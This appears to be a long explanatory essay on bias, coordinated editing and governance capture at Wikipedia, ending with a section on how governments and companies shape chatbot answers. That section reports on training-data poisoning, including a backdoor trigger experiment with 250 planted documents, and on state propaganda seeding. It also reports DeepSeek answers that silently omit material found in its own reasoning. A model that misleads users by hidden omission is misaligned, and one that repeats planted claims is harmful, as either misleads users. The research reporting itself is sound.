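A full lock stops ordinary editors from changing an article while they argue on its talk page. The "Gaza genocide" article was fully locked in November 2025 when Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, called it "particularly egregious", Gizmodo reported. He objected that the opening stated without attribution that Israel was committing genocide, a claim he called "highly contested", according to Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025). Wales made this case on the talk page, as any other editor would have to.

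Editors of the Gaza article disagree about how contested the claim is among reliable sources. Under the neutrality rule, editors should attribute a seriously contested claim ("UN investigators concluded that...") and state a settled one as fact, because attributing everything would give fringe views undue weight. Both sides could therefore follow the same rule and write different opening sentences.

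Noticeboards are public pages where editors take a question to people who haven't been part of the argument. Separate boards cover neutrality, the reliability of sources and the enforcement of Arbitration Committee rulings. On the enforcement board, administrators indefinitely barred TarnishedPath, an editor with more than 54,000 edits, from the topic of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, according to JNS's *Wikipedia bans anti-Israel editor from editing articles on Israeli-Palestinian conflict*.

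The committee's 2025 ruling also lets administrators restrict editors without a finding of misconduct. *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed* (Bri, 2025) explains that administrators can limit an editor to making at most a third of their edits in any 30 days on pages about the conflict. The limit is meant to hinder people who come to Wikipedia for one cause.

Banning editors does not by itself change their earlier edits. In *Damage Done* (2026), the Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, complained that banned editors' work remains unreviewed. The complaint applies only loosely to the Zionism sentence, since many editors had examined that sentence before the ban. It is more worrying for the thousands of small edits on quieter pages, which perhaps nobody has checked.

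### Which sources count

Wikipedia's rules require reliable sources, so it matters a great deal which publications editors accept. Its "perennial sources" list records the outcomes of past arguments about repeatedly debated publications. Reason's *Can You Trust Wikipedia?* describes the list's color code. Green marks generally reliable sources, such as the Associated Press and Reuters. Yellow marks sources on which editors haven't agreed, such as *The Daily Beast*. Red marks generally unreliable sources, such as *The Epoch Times* and *The Federalist*. Editors have blacklisted Breitbart.

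Editors, not a committee, draw up the list of source ratings. They discuss a publication, usually on the noticeboard for sources, then a closing editor judges the result and someone adds it to the list. The rating therefore depends on who takes part. In June 2024 editors rated the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) unreliable on Israel and Zionism. The ADL later noted that several of the editors whom the Arbitration Committee banned had been active in those discussions. A single rating affects every article that might cite the publication, so it can matter more than a months-long dispute over one sentence.

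Editors treat people's own websites separately from the list, and accept them only for limited claims about their authors. A columnist for Prospect who has blogged for more than 20 years found that only three of the 29 citations in the Wikipedia article about him led to his own site.

Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia with Wales and left in 2002, objects that very few of the heavily restricted sources are left-wing. *Reason* agrees that editors have marked far more right-wing sources as questionable, though editors also approach *Daily Kos* and *CounterPunch* with caution. Wales says that the right has more low-quality outlets and suggests that conservative billionaires fund better ones. Settling the dispute would take a measure of accuracy that doesn't depend on the editors' politics, because biased editing and a real difference in quality could both explain why more right-wing sources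 are restricted.

### The charge of left-wing bias

Sanger says the left has come to dominate Wikipedia, and that a well-informed reader shouldn't be able to tell the writers' position from a neutral article. Elon Musk calls the site "Wokepedia" and an "extension of legacy media propaganda", and in 2025 he launched Grokipedia, a rival encyclopedia written by a language model. Their favorite example is the article on Donald Trump, whose introduction ends with the statement that historians rank him among the worst US presidents. Wales says it is "not our fault" if readers come away with a negative impression, presumably because editors took it from the sources.

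Betty Wills, a former editor who describes herself as a centrist, told Reason about an argument over whether Trump had called Haiti and El Salvador "shithole" countries. Wills wanted the article to mention that two Republican senators who were in the room denied hearing the remark. Another editor overruled her because most reliable sources reported as fact that he said it. Editors later barred Wills from the Trump page. This is mainly Wills's account, but it shows how the rule on proportion can keep a dissent out of an article that fairly summarizes the press, even when readers would want to know about it.

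Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu, in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (2018), compared the political slant of 3,918 pairs of articles on US politics from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They counted phrases that one party in Congress used much more than the other, such as "death tax" (Republican) and "estate tax" (Democratic). About 73% of the Wikipedia articles contained such phrases, against 34% of Britannica's, and Wikipedia leaned further toward the Democrats. Much of the gap came from the greater length of Wikipedia's articles, and the gap shrank with more revisions, so that heavily revised articles were about as neutral as Britannica's.

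This method finds articles that sound like one party, but it doesn't check whether they are accurate. The text also dates from before Trump's first campaign, so the study doesn't cover the period Wills complains about.

In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared the two encyclopedias' current articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. They matched each politician to experts' scores for their party on nine ideological dimensions. Four language models then rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favor. The models rated Wikipedia's articles as biased 29.7% of the time, compared with 39% for Grokipedia's. Wikipedia's bias tended to favor socially liberal politicians. Vlahos and colleagues also cite earlier work that found a mild to moderate tendency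 to describe right-of-center figures more negatively than left-of-center ones.

The 29.7% is not a reliable estimate of the share of Wikipedia that is biased, because the models used as judges disagreed widely. Across the two encyclopedias, DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral and Claude rated 25% neutral. The direction of the slant is more believable than its size, since it matches what Greenstein and Zhu found by a different method. Earlier studies found that most of these models lean left themselves, which if anything might cause them to miss some of the slant.

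In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019), Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues estimated editors' politics from whether they worked more on liberal or conservative topics, and surveyed some editors to check that this matched their views. Articles whose editors were a balanced mix of left and right scored higher for quality than articles by like-minded editors or moderates. The effect was clearest for political articles, and mixed teams had longer arguments that cited Wikipedia's policies more often. But the quality score came from a program that imitates Wikipedia's own grades, which depend heavily on things like length, structure and references. The study is therefore better evidence that opponents write fuller articles than that they write fairer ones. It also fits Greenstein and Zhu's finding that more revisions were associated with less slant.

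Sverrir Steinsson (2023), in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, examined how about 60 Wikipedia articles on pseudoscience, conspiracy theories and other fringe subjects had changed since the site's early years. Early versions often treated fringe ideas as one side of a debate, and later versions called them false. The neutrality rule stayed in place throughout, but editors came to interpret it differently. Editors who wanted to present both sides lost a series of early disputes, and many left or were banned, which made it easier for the other side to win later disputes.

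That process made Wikipedia more accurate about homeopathy. Sanger complains, in effect, that the same thing happened in politics, where the losing side more often had a reasonable case. Steinsson's articles can't show whether that happened, but the process doesn't depend on the losing side being wrong.

People at Wikipedia have accepted some of the criticism. Wales told Reason that it would be a mistake to be complacent, and he leads a working group on the neutrality rule. Sanger wants Wikipedia to allow competing articles on the same subject. Wales calls that a "terrible idea" because it would end the arguments that force opponents to write one text together. The evidence from mixed teams supports Wales on this point, but Sanger has a stronger case about who stays to argue.

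### Pressure on editors

The Soviet cabinet could send its encyclopedia's editors a decree, but nobody at Wikipedia could carry out one from a government. People who want to change its contents therefore try to influence the Wikimedia Foundation or individual editors, or edit it themselves.

In an April 2025 letter, the US Department of Justice accused the Wikimedia Foundation of letting foreign actors spread propaganda and threatened its tax-exempt status. The Foundation has also sued the British government over an online safety law that it fears could take away editors' anonymity. In *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026), the pro-Palestinian coalition Tech for Palestine accuses the ADL, the Heritage Foundation (a conservative US think tank) and others of trying to expose and intimidate editors.

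Editors in Tech for Palestine's channel on the chat service Discord coordinated their work on pages about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and in April 2025 the Arbitration Committee banned two people from the site after reviewing a 244-page dossier, according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025). Some editors called the decision toothless and late. Pro-Israel groups had coordinated editing earlier. Emails leaked in 2008 described a plan by CAMERA, a US media watchdog, for sympathetic editors to become administrators while hiding their interest in the subject, and at least five editors received lifetime bans.

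Anonymity protects editors from officials and employers, but it also hides people who coordinate. Sanger wants the 62 most powerful account holders to give their names and would let ordinary editors stay anonymous. Wales calls this probably Sanger's worst idea, citing the risk to people who edit from authoritarian countries. In 2021 the Foundation banned seven users from a mainland Chinese group, citing the danger of "capture", which happened to Croatian Wikipedia.

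### The rule against model-written articles

In March 2026 English Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule against using language models to write or rewrite articles. It has two main exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest small corrections to their own prose, if they check the suggestions and the model adds nothing new, and they may use one to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia. The rule applies only to the English edition, since each edition sets its own rules.

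Text written by language models is hard to check against Wikipedia's content rules. In seconds, a model can produce a fluent paragraph with footnotes to books that don't exist or don't support it, and a volunteer may need an hour to look them all up. In 2025, editors made it easier to delete obvious cases without the usual week of discussion, such as pages where someone had pasted in the chatbot's reply to the user along with the article.

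The rule is hard to enforce, because a careful user can delete the signs of AI writing and some people write like chatbots anyway. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, reported in November that overworked editors were still debating how and when to use AI. Adair thinks they should use it to find missing facts. The rule allows that, since an editor can find a source with a model's help, then read it and write the sentence themselves.

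### What the system costs

The dispute over the Zionism sentence lasted about five months, from first edit to verdict. The arbitration case involved hundreds of users, and by early February 2025 its outcome had drawn nearly 60 kilobytes of comments, or about 10,000 words. One editor said that the case and its predecessors exhaust "the community's will to engage". Simple vandalism usually disappears much faster, but removing a subtle slant takes as long as volunteers need to argue about it.

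Those volunteers are few for the size of the site. English Wikipedia has almost 50 million registered accounts but 822 administrators, according to Reason's count. Only 49 people can check whether two accounts share an internet address to catch sockpuppets. Wikipedia's human page views have fallen as people turn to chatbots, which may make it harder to recruit new editors.

A few experienced editors can therefore have a large influence. *The Lone Editor as a Source of Knowledge Bias Concerning Israel* (Lir, 2026) examines one of them, Iskandar323, who edited for nearly twelve years before being permanently banned in early 2026. Lir, writing for an Israeli security institute, treats the case as an example of anti-Israel bias. The case also shows how much Wikipedia depends on people who will work on a subject for a decade, because its enforcers have to come from the same small pool.

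Most articles never get this much attention. Adair found that Wikipedia's 700-word article about him had no errors, but it dwelt on trivial events, missed bigger ones and contained no criticism. He didn't fix it because the site's conflict-of-interest policy discourages people from editing their own biographies, so someone else would have to notice the problems.

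## How a small group took over Croatian Wikipedia

Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, and each chooses its own administrators and sets its own rules. All editions share some basic principles, and a few elected volunteers called stewards hold powers across all of them, but the Wikimedia Foundation rarely intervenes in how an edition governs itself.

Wikipedia's procedures for settling disputes depend on local people who have no stake in the dispute. Croatian Wikipedia lacked such people from about 2011 to 2020, because a group of far-right administrators held its offices and used their powers against anyone who challenged their articles. Researchers use the term governance capture for a small group taking over the offices and rules of a self-governing project for its own ends.

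### How the group gained the offices

Croatian Wikipedia opened in February 2003. Its founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with editors.

On Wikipedia, a "bureaucrat" is an editor who can appoint and remove administrators. For a time, one member of the new generation was practically the only active bureaucrat on the Croatian edition, so people rose to office through personal connections with the core group. A second leading member set up private channels on Discord and Telegram, where the group agreed on its positions before presenting them on the site. According to a steward, this person installed friendly administrators and two "checkusers", the editors whose job is to catch sockpuppets.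 One of the checkusers later fabricated data to clear the leader during an investigation. The Foundation's 2021 report, quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*, concluded that the group appeared to consist of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies".

Croatian Wikipedia had no written policy on when administrators could block people. One administrator blocked an editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias and cited a rule against hate speech. Administrators kept removing another editor's work on LGBT subjects because they found fault with its language or style.

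In *Disinformation, Platform Governance, and Critical Information Literacy* (2026), Dijana Šobota of the University of Zagreb describes "process manipulation" by administrators, who rejected edits over the formatting of citations or falsely claimed that sources were missing. Editors found these objections hard to fight because most cited a real Wikipedia rule. The administrators also locked politically sensitive pages, such as those about the Yugoslav leader Josip Broz Tito, and used fake accounts to create the appearance of agreement.

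### The Jasenovac article

Jasenovac was the third-largest concentration camp in Europe during the Second World War. The Ustaša, a Croatian fascist movement that governed a Nazi puppet state from 1941 to 1945, ran it and killed Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents there. Maynooth University puts the number of dead at 83,145.

The English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias called Jasenovac a "concentration and extermination camp", but between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp". Prisoners did do forced labor at Jasenovac, so the new label was partly true, like the sentences that Ruwiki's editors shortened, but it left out that prisoners were killed there.

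The article also gave historians' accounts of the number of victims the same weight as the much lower estimates of known Holocaust deniers. A reader might have taken this for balance. Wikipedia's neutrality rule requires proportionate coverage, but the administrators decided what counted as proportionate. According to Smallbones (2021), they took the same approach to the wars of the 1990s, relying on biased and unreliable sources and playing down the UN war crimes convictions of Croatians.

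If an editor wanted to restore the words "extermination camp", sockpuppets could outnumber them on the talk page, and the checkusers who should have exposed the sockpuppets owed their posts to the group. An administrator could then block the editor, and only another administrator could undo the block. One Croatian editor compared the administrators to "medieval lords" who feared only that another administrator might object.

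### Ten years in public view

Apart from the private chats and the checkusers' data, all of this was public, including the changes to the Jasenovac article, which were in its page history. Editors began complaining about the administrators in about 2007, and newspapers were covering the story by 2010. In September 2013 the Croatian daily *Jutarnji list* put the story on its front page, and two days later the education minister, Željko Jovanović, told pupils and students to avoid the site.

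Also in 2013, volunteers opened a request for comment on Meta-Wiki, where editors from all the editions discuss shared business, but the group stayed in power for another seven years. By 2018 journalists were writing about the Jasenovac article in particular. Milekić's *Croatian-language Wikipedia* (2018), for example, reported that the article described Jasenovac as a simple "labour camp".

Public complaints achieved so little partly because nobody outside the edition had a clear duty to act on them. Discussions on Meta-Wiki are mostly in English, so many participants presumably could not read the articles in question. When volunteers complained there about similar abuses on Azerbaijani Wikipedia, including revisionist articles on the Armenian genocide, the request ended in July 2019 with the removal of one administrator, though a steward acknowledged that the edition's problems went deeper.

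An editor called GregorB published an exposé of the Croatian edition in *The Signpost* in August 2019. In October the same editor opened a new request for comment on Meta-Wiki, which proposed "serious actions" (Smallbones and Bri, 2019, *December discussions around the wiki*). In November 2020 a separate request ended with the group's leader, who edited as Kubura, being banned from every Wikimedia project. One participant said Kubura had an "army of socks" (extra accounts run by the same person). The Record credited the ban to the Wikimedia Foundation, but volunteers had decided on it, and by then they had also pushed out many of the other administrators.

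While volunteers were debating the ban, the Foundation began planning an outside review. It hired an expert who spoke the language and had decades of experience analyzing organized disinformation, and published the findings in June 2021 without the expert's name, presumably to prevent harassment. The expert confirmed what editors had been saying for years, warned that the banned administrators might return under new accounts, and called the "evident failure" of requests for comment on Meta-Wiki a weakness of the whole movement. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, admitted that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks". Commenting on the *Signpost* report, Smallbones wrote that the volunteers deserved all the credit ten times over, having tried for ten years with little help from the Foundation.

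By 2013, editors had documented the main problems and Kubura's part in them. The page histories preserved the evidence, a record that most subscribers to the Soviet encyclopedia did not have. But a public record helps only if someone independent can act on it. On Croatian Wikipedia, the people editors complained about also handled the complaints, and nobody from outside overruled them until 2020.

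### Why Serbian Wikipedia went a different way

The expert traced the capture partly to Wikipedia's decision to split one language edition into several. Croats, Serbs and Bosnians can mostly understand each other, and Wikipedia first had a single Serbo-Croatian edition, started in January 2002. Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian editions followed within about a year. According to the expert, the split let editors sort themselves by political viewpoint and left each new edition without the mix of opinions that usually keeps an article fair. The expert recommended that the editions choose their administrators jointly and consider merging again. Merging would meet resistance, since some Croatian speakers reject the idea that Serbo-Croatian is a language.

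This explanation doesn't account for why no group took over the Serbian and Bosnian editions, which came out of the same split. To understand the difference, Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people between April and October 2022, including five Croatian editors, four Serbian editors and five people who worked across editions. They labeled the transcripts line by line and grouped the labels into themes.

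| Edition | Articles | Active editors per month | Devices reading it per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million |
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million |

(The figures for editors and devices are averages since 2016.)

Kharazian and colleagues propose that capture becomes likely when three conditions coincide, one of which is that the edition is worth taking over. The Croatian and Serbian editions had equally large audiences, and their readers cared about national history. Nationalists had less to gain from the Serbo-Croatian edition, which a Serbian editor described as a place for "outcasts". It had fewer readers, partly because search engines direct people to the national editions. This condition explains why the two smallest projects weren't captured, but not why the Croatian edition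 was and the Serbian one wasn't.

The next condition is how easily newcomers could gain office, which differed between the two projects in their early years. A founder of Serbian Wikipedia made anyone who stayed and edited for a month an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months a bureaucrat. Although nationalists could qualify too, this gave the project more people to deal with trouble and gave office to people who disagreed with each other. One editor recalled a split between liberals and right-wingers that was "really like 50-50", so neither side could easily use the offices against the other.

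The remaining condition is that personal ties governed the wiki instead of written procedure. As late as June 2021, Croatian Wikipedia's page on administrators gave no way to remove one. It had a few general paragraphs, a list of names, and a quotation from Jimmy Wales discouraging people from treating administrators as all-powerful. Serbian Wikipedia, by contrast, has rules for both appointing and removing administrators. To vote in these elections, an account must be at least three months old and have made a certain number of recent edits, which makes it harder to rig them with sockpuppets, as the Croatian group did. Serbia also had a local Wikimedia chapter, a registered nonprofit. Chapters generally stay out of content disputes, but they bring in outsiders who might notice a takeover.

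If this account is right, the split was only part of the cause. It helped create editions with a national audience, which made them worth capturing, but whether anyone succeeded depended on how each edition was run. This weakens the case for merging the editions but supports the expert's proposal to choose administrators jointly, which would make it harder for one faction to appoint its friends.

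The evidence for the three conditions is weaker than the result suggests. The researchers compared only two editions worth capturing, and these differed in both openness and written rules, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. Serbian Wikipedia also had about 75% more active editors than Croatian Wikipedia. The capture probably caused some of that gap, since several interviewees said that many Croatian editors had left because of the hostility, but Serbian also has about 50% more native speakers than Croatian.

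The missing rules may also be partly a result of the capture, because administrators who abuse their powers have no reason to write a policy limiting them. The new administrators had added some basic rules by July 2022, but a proposed blocking policy was still under discussion that October.

Much of the account of Croatian Wikipedia's early years comes from a founder of the Serbian edition, who had some reason to think its approach was better. The researchers don't speak the languages, so they did the interviews in English and used machine translation to check the answers against talk pages. They wrote to two former Croatian Wikipedia administrators who were said to have played key roles, but neither replied.

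### The Serbian bans of 2026

Serbian Wikipedia's reputation as the edition that resisted capture has since weakened. On March 30, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation globally banned at least six of its editors, according to *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026). Three were administrators, and two of those were also bureaucrats. Such bans are uncommon, with 93 imposed between 2012 and September 2021, according to *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2021).

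The Foundation gave no public reasons, as usual. Bluerasberry and colleagues think it was probably responding to a controversy over nationalist bias. In 2024 the Serbian magazine *Vreme* had criticized Serbian Wikipedia's coverage of the Yugoslav Wars, and in 2025 another, *Radar*, reported that its articles on Serbia's anti-corruption protests used pro-government framing. The 2021 report on Croatian Wikipedia had already noted that the Serbian edition was susceptible to nationalist bias.

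Other Serbian editors defended the six who were banned. An experienced editor, who asked to remain anonymous, told *The Signpost* that the six had no apparent connection to each other and included supporters of the government, opponents of it, and people with little interest in politics. If so, they were unlike the Croatian group, which had coordinated in private for years. Serbian editors drafted an open letter to the Foundation, and one who signed it called the comparison with Croatia a "false equivalence". Three more administrators gave up their powers.

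Not everyone objected to the bans. An anonymous user told *Vreme* that they were a great success for freedom of knowledge, and an editor on English Wikipedia said that one of the six had a record of biased editing there too. The same editor urged patience, noting that the Foundation had published its report on Croatian Wikipedia about seven months after Kubura's ban. Others replied that the cases were different, because years of complaints about Kubura were already public in 2020.

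The Foundation may have good reason to stay silent, since explaining a ban could identify the people who complained. Several people who helped *The Signpost* with its report also asked for anonymity, citing their safety. But the silence leaves readers with the opposite problem to the one they had in Croatia, because they can look up every edit the six made but can't tell which ones, if any, led to the bans. The remaining editors don't know what to avoid. The edition now has ten active administrators for more than 704,000 articles.

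## Who can change a model's answers, and how

The group that captured Croatian Wikipedia first had to win positions on the site, and every article it rewrote kept a public edit history. Changing a chatbot's answers requires no such position, and most changes leave no record that users can read. The answers depend on training, fine-tuning, the system prompt and retrieval, and in many products also on filters, which are separate programs that block questions or answers. Different people control each of these.

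| Point of control | Who can use it | How fast it acts | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, and anyone whose web pages the developer collects | Months, when the company trains a new model | The text itself, but only for open collections |
| Retrieval | The search operator, the developer, and anyone who publishes web pages | Hours or days | The links, if the chatbot shows them |
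| Fine-tuning | The developer | Days or weeks | Only the answers |
| Filters | The operator | Minutes | A refusal or an error message |
| System prompt | The operator | Minutes | Nothing, unless the company publishes the prompt or a user extracts it |

Governments can use the first two directly, by publishing text. To use the others they have to put pressure on a company.

### State media in the training text

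Developers choose what their models learn from, but they gather most of it from the open web, so anyone who publishes a lot of free text, as governments do, has some influence on the models' answers.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this influence for China. They began with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Then they searched for long matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia.

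Match rates varied widely by subject. Documents about soccer or the weather matched at about the overall rate, while those that named political leaders and institutions matched at rates between 3% and 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still include most of this text.

Outsiders can't search the training data of commercial models, so Waight and colleagues tested what those models had memorized. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state's articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

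To learn whether this text changes answers, the researchers gave extra training to Llama 2 13b, a Meta model whose weights are public. One copy received scripted news, another received unscripted news from state-controlled outlets on the same subjects and dates, and a third received ordinary Chinese web text. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the first copy's answers in Chinese were more favorable to China's government than the original model's. Asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model said it was, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles replied that China was a democratic country. All three kinds of text made the model's answers more favorable to the government, and scripted news had the largest effect.

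The 80% measures how often an answer was more favorable, not by how much. Llama 2 had also been trained on little Chinese text, so a few thousand articles probably changed its answers more than they would change those of a model already trained on much of the Chinese web.

The researchers also put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, translated into one language to hide which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favorable to China's government 75.3% of the time, against about 50% for questions unrelated to China. The gap also appeared with real users' questions. The researchers then looked at 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language. Where the press was less free, models tended to favor the government more in the local language than in English.

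The 37-country result is a correlation, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge. People who write in Chinese may view China's government more favorably for reasons of their own, though the Llama experiment suggests that scripted text has an additional effect. A company could hide the gap between languages by translating every question into English before the model answers it. This would leave the influence in place but remove the easiest way to notice it.

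Independent news outlets may be making the imbalance worse by blocking the programs that collect web pages. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb, another open collection. They counted any outlet that a government owns, funds or heavily influences, and separated those with editorial independence, such as the BBC, from those under government control, such as Russia's RT. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages in English in 2013 and 93% by mid-2025. The last big jump came when independent outlets began blocking collection and the number of their pages fell several-fold. Controlled outlets mostly continued to allow it.

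State media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of English web pages in 2025, down from 0.36% in 2013. The 93% figure also depends on the 2025 labels, which are the first to count Voice of America's parent agency as controlled. With the 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%, still a large change. State media supply a larger share of pages in languages with little text online, including 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones. Well over half of those pages come from controlled outlets.

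Developers can filter such text out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how a developer removed Russian state propaganda from its training data, which the developer believes nobody had done before. The developer argues that Russian law punishes people who publicly disagree with the state on subjects such as LGBT rights, so Russian-language text about these subjects is one-sided before anyone collects it. This is a good argument, and because the developer published it, other people can dispute it. But a developer could use the same method to remove the views of a government's critics, and someone reading the model's answers could not tell which the developer had removed.

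### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that publish pro-Kremlin claims. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but hardly anyone reads the sites. One of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Many researchers therefore think the network is trying to reach search engines and language models instead of people.

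Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that a Moscow-based network had spread. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, they reported that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard hadn't published its full list of questions, that the questions were obscure, and that its count included answers that flagged the claims as disinformation. In their own test, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times each, in both Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. In a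 third of the other answers that cited the network, the chatbot presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

Almost all the citations came in answers to very specific questions, such as those about particular laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the usual cause is a "data void", a subject that reliable sources have barely covered, so searches return whatever is available. They see little sign of successful manipulation.

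The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because ten of the 13 questions were already specific. The two explanations are also compatible. Someone who wanted to plant a false claim would do best to choose a subject that no newspaper had covered, and a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many such gaps even if nobody picks them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids on purpose. Their results do show that someone who asks an ordinary question about the war is unlikely to get a Pravda article.

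Later tests support that. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, collected 300 answers about the war from four chatbots in five languages for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group. About 18% cited sources linked to the Russian state, but only two links went to the Pravda network. State-linked sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian opinion.

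*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a 2026 test by the British think tank Demos that used more extreme material. Demos tested models from five companies on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group that the founder of the Wagner mercenary force set up. One claim was that Ukraine used dead soldiers in meat products. The models rejected or debunked the claims in 52% of their answers. In 16.6% they endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, and in another 30.9% they discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a retired model that was never in ChatGPT, and Mistral also distinguished the bare model from its finished product. These are fair points about the percentages, but developers build many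 other products on models like these.

It is harder to tell how much of the network's text has entered training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research lab at the US think tank Atlantic Council, counted about 40,000 English Pravda pages in Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training collections, up from 37 a year earlier. Most of these pages are too recent to have reached the model the lab tested, Llama 3.1 405B Base, so the lab used older propaganda. When given the opening of a 2023 RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model produced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times.

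The same method recovered nothing from another Russian operation, even though the archive held almost 10,000 of its pages. The archive saved a Chinese network's articles as blank pages because the collecting software doesn't run the scripts that load their text. Whether a website's text gets into a model therefore depends partly on how the site is built.

DFRLab predicts that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew" future answers about Russian foreign policy. It cites an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 planted documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish after a particular phrase. No other text in the training data contradicted those documents, but a great deal of accurate reporting contradicts false claims about the war in Ukraine. The prediction is more plausible for obscure subjects, where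 Alyukov and colleagues found the problem in search results.

A company can block a site from its search results in minutes, but it can't easily remove a claim from a model's weights. Claims from a blocked site can also still reach chatbots through Wikipedia, which chatbots learn from and often search. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia's contributors had used Pravda sites as sources.

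Li and colleagues tested how language models answer when a search finds only state media. They asked four older models which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to, in the languages of the countries that claimed them. Fetching Wikipedia articles made the English answers agree with Wikipedia more often in seven of eight tests. Fetching state media reduced agreement with Wikipedia in eight of 16 tests and increased it in two. When the models got articles only from the country whose language the user wrote in, the answers moved toward that country's claim. They moved furthest when the articles were ones the country had published in English for foreigners. Pooling articles from all the rival governments made the answers more consistent across languages, but no more accurate by Wikipedia's standard.

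### China's rules for public chatbots

The company that runs a chatbot controls its fine-tuning and filters, so a government that wants to use them has to tell the company what it wants. China does so in detail. Its binding Interim Measures of 2023 require companies that offer chatbots to the public to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. A technical standard, in force since November 1, 2025, describes how to test for this.

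The standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), lists 31 kinds of risk. Many would appear on any company's list, such as defamation, violence and leaks of personal information. The first group covers violations of "socialist core values" and includes incitement to subvert state power and harm to the "national image". A company is supposed to prepare three sets of test questions and update them at least once a month:

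- At least 2,000 questions that might lead the model to produce harmful content. At least 90% of the answers in a sample must be free of all 31 risks.
- At least 500 questions that the model should refuse. It must refuse at least 95% of those sampled.
- At least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". It may refuse no more than 5% of those sampled.

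Companies must also keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update it weekly. They must not collect training text from any source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy".

*GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), a catalog entry for the standard, lists it as "recommended", so the quotas are not binding in themselves. But the standard is meant to support the process companies use to register their chatbots with the government, so they have a strong reason to meet it. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University group that translated the text, doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and release new models so often.

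A company would fail the third set of questions if its chatbot refused every question about Chinese politics. To pass, the chatbot has to discuss the political system and history and give acceptable answers. Measuring censorship only by counting refusals therefore misses part of it.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern in DeepSeek before the standard took effect. Researchers asked DeepSeek about 646 politically sensitive topics, and it returned an error or an empty answer for only 12. DeepSeek also displays the reasoning it writes before its answer, so the researchers could compare the two. The answer often left out material that appeared in the reasoning, most noticeably when the question mentioned the Chinese government or calls to mobilize. A user who read only the answer would have no sign that something was missing. Ruwiki's cuts work the same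 way, except that a researcher can find the deleted words in the page history.

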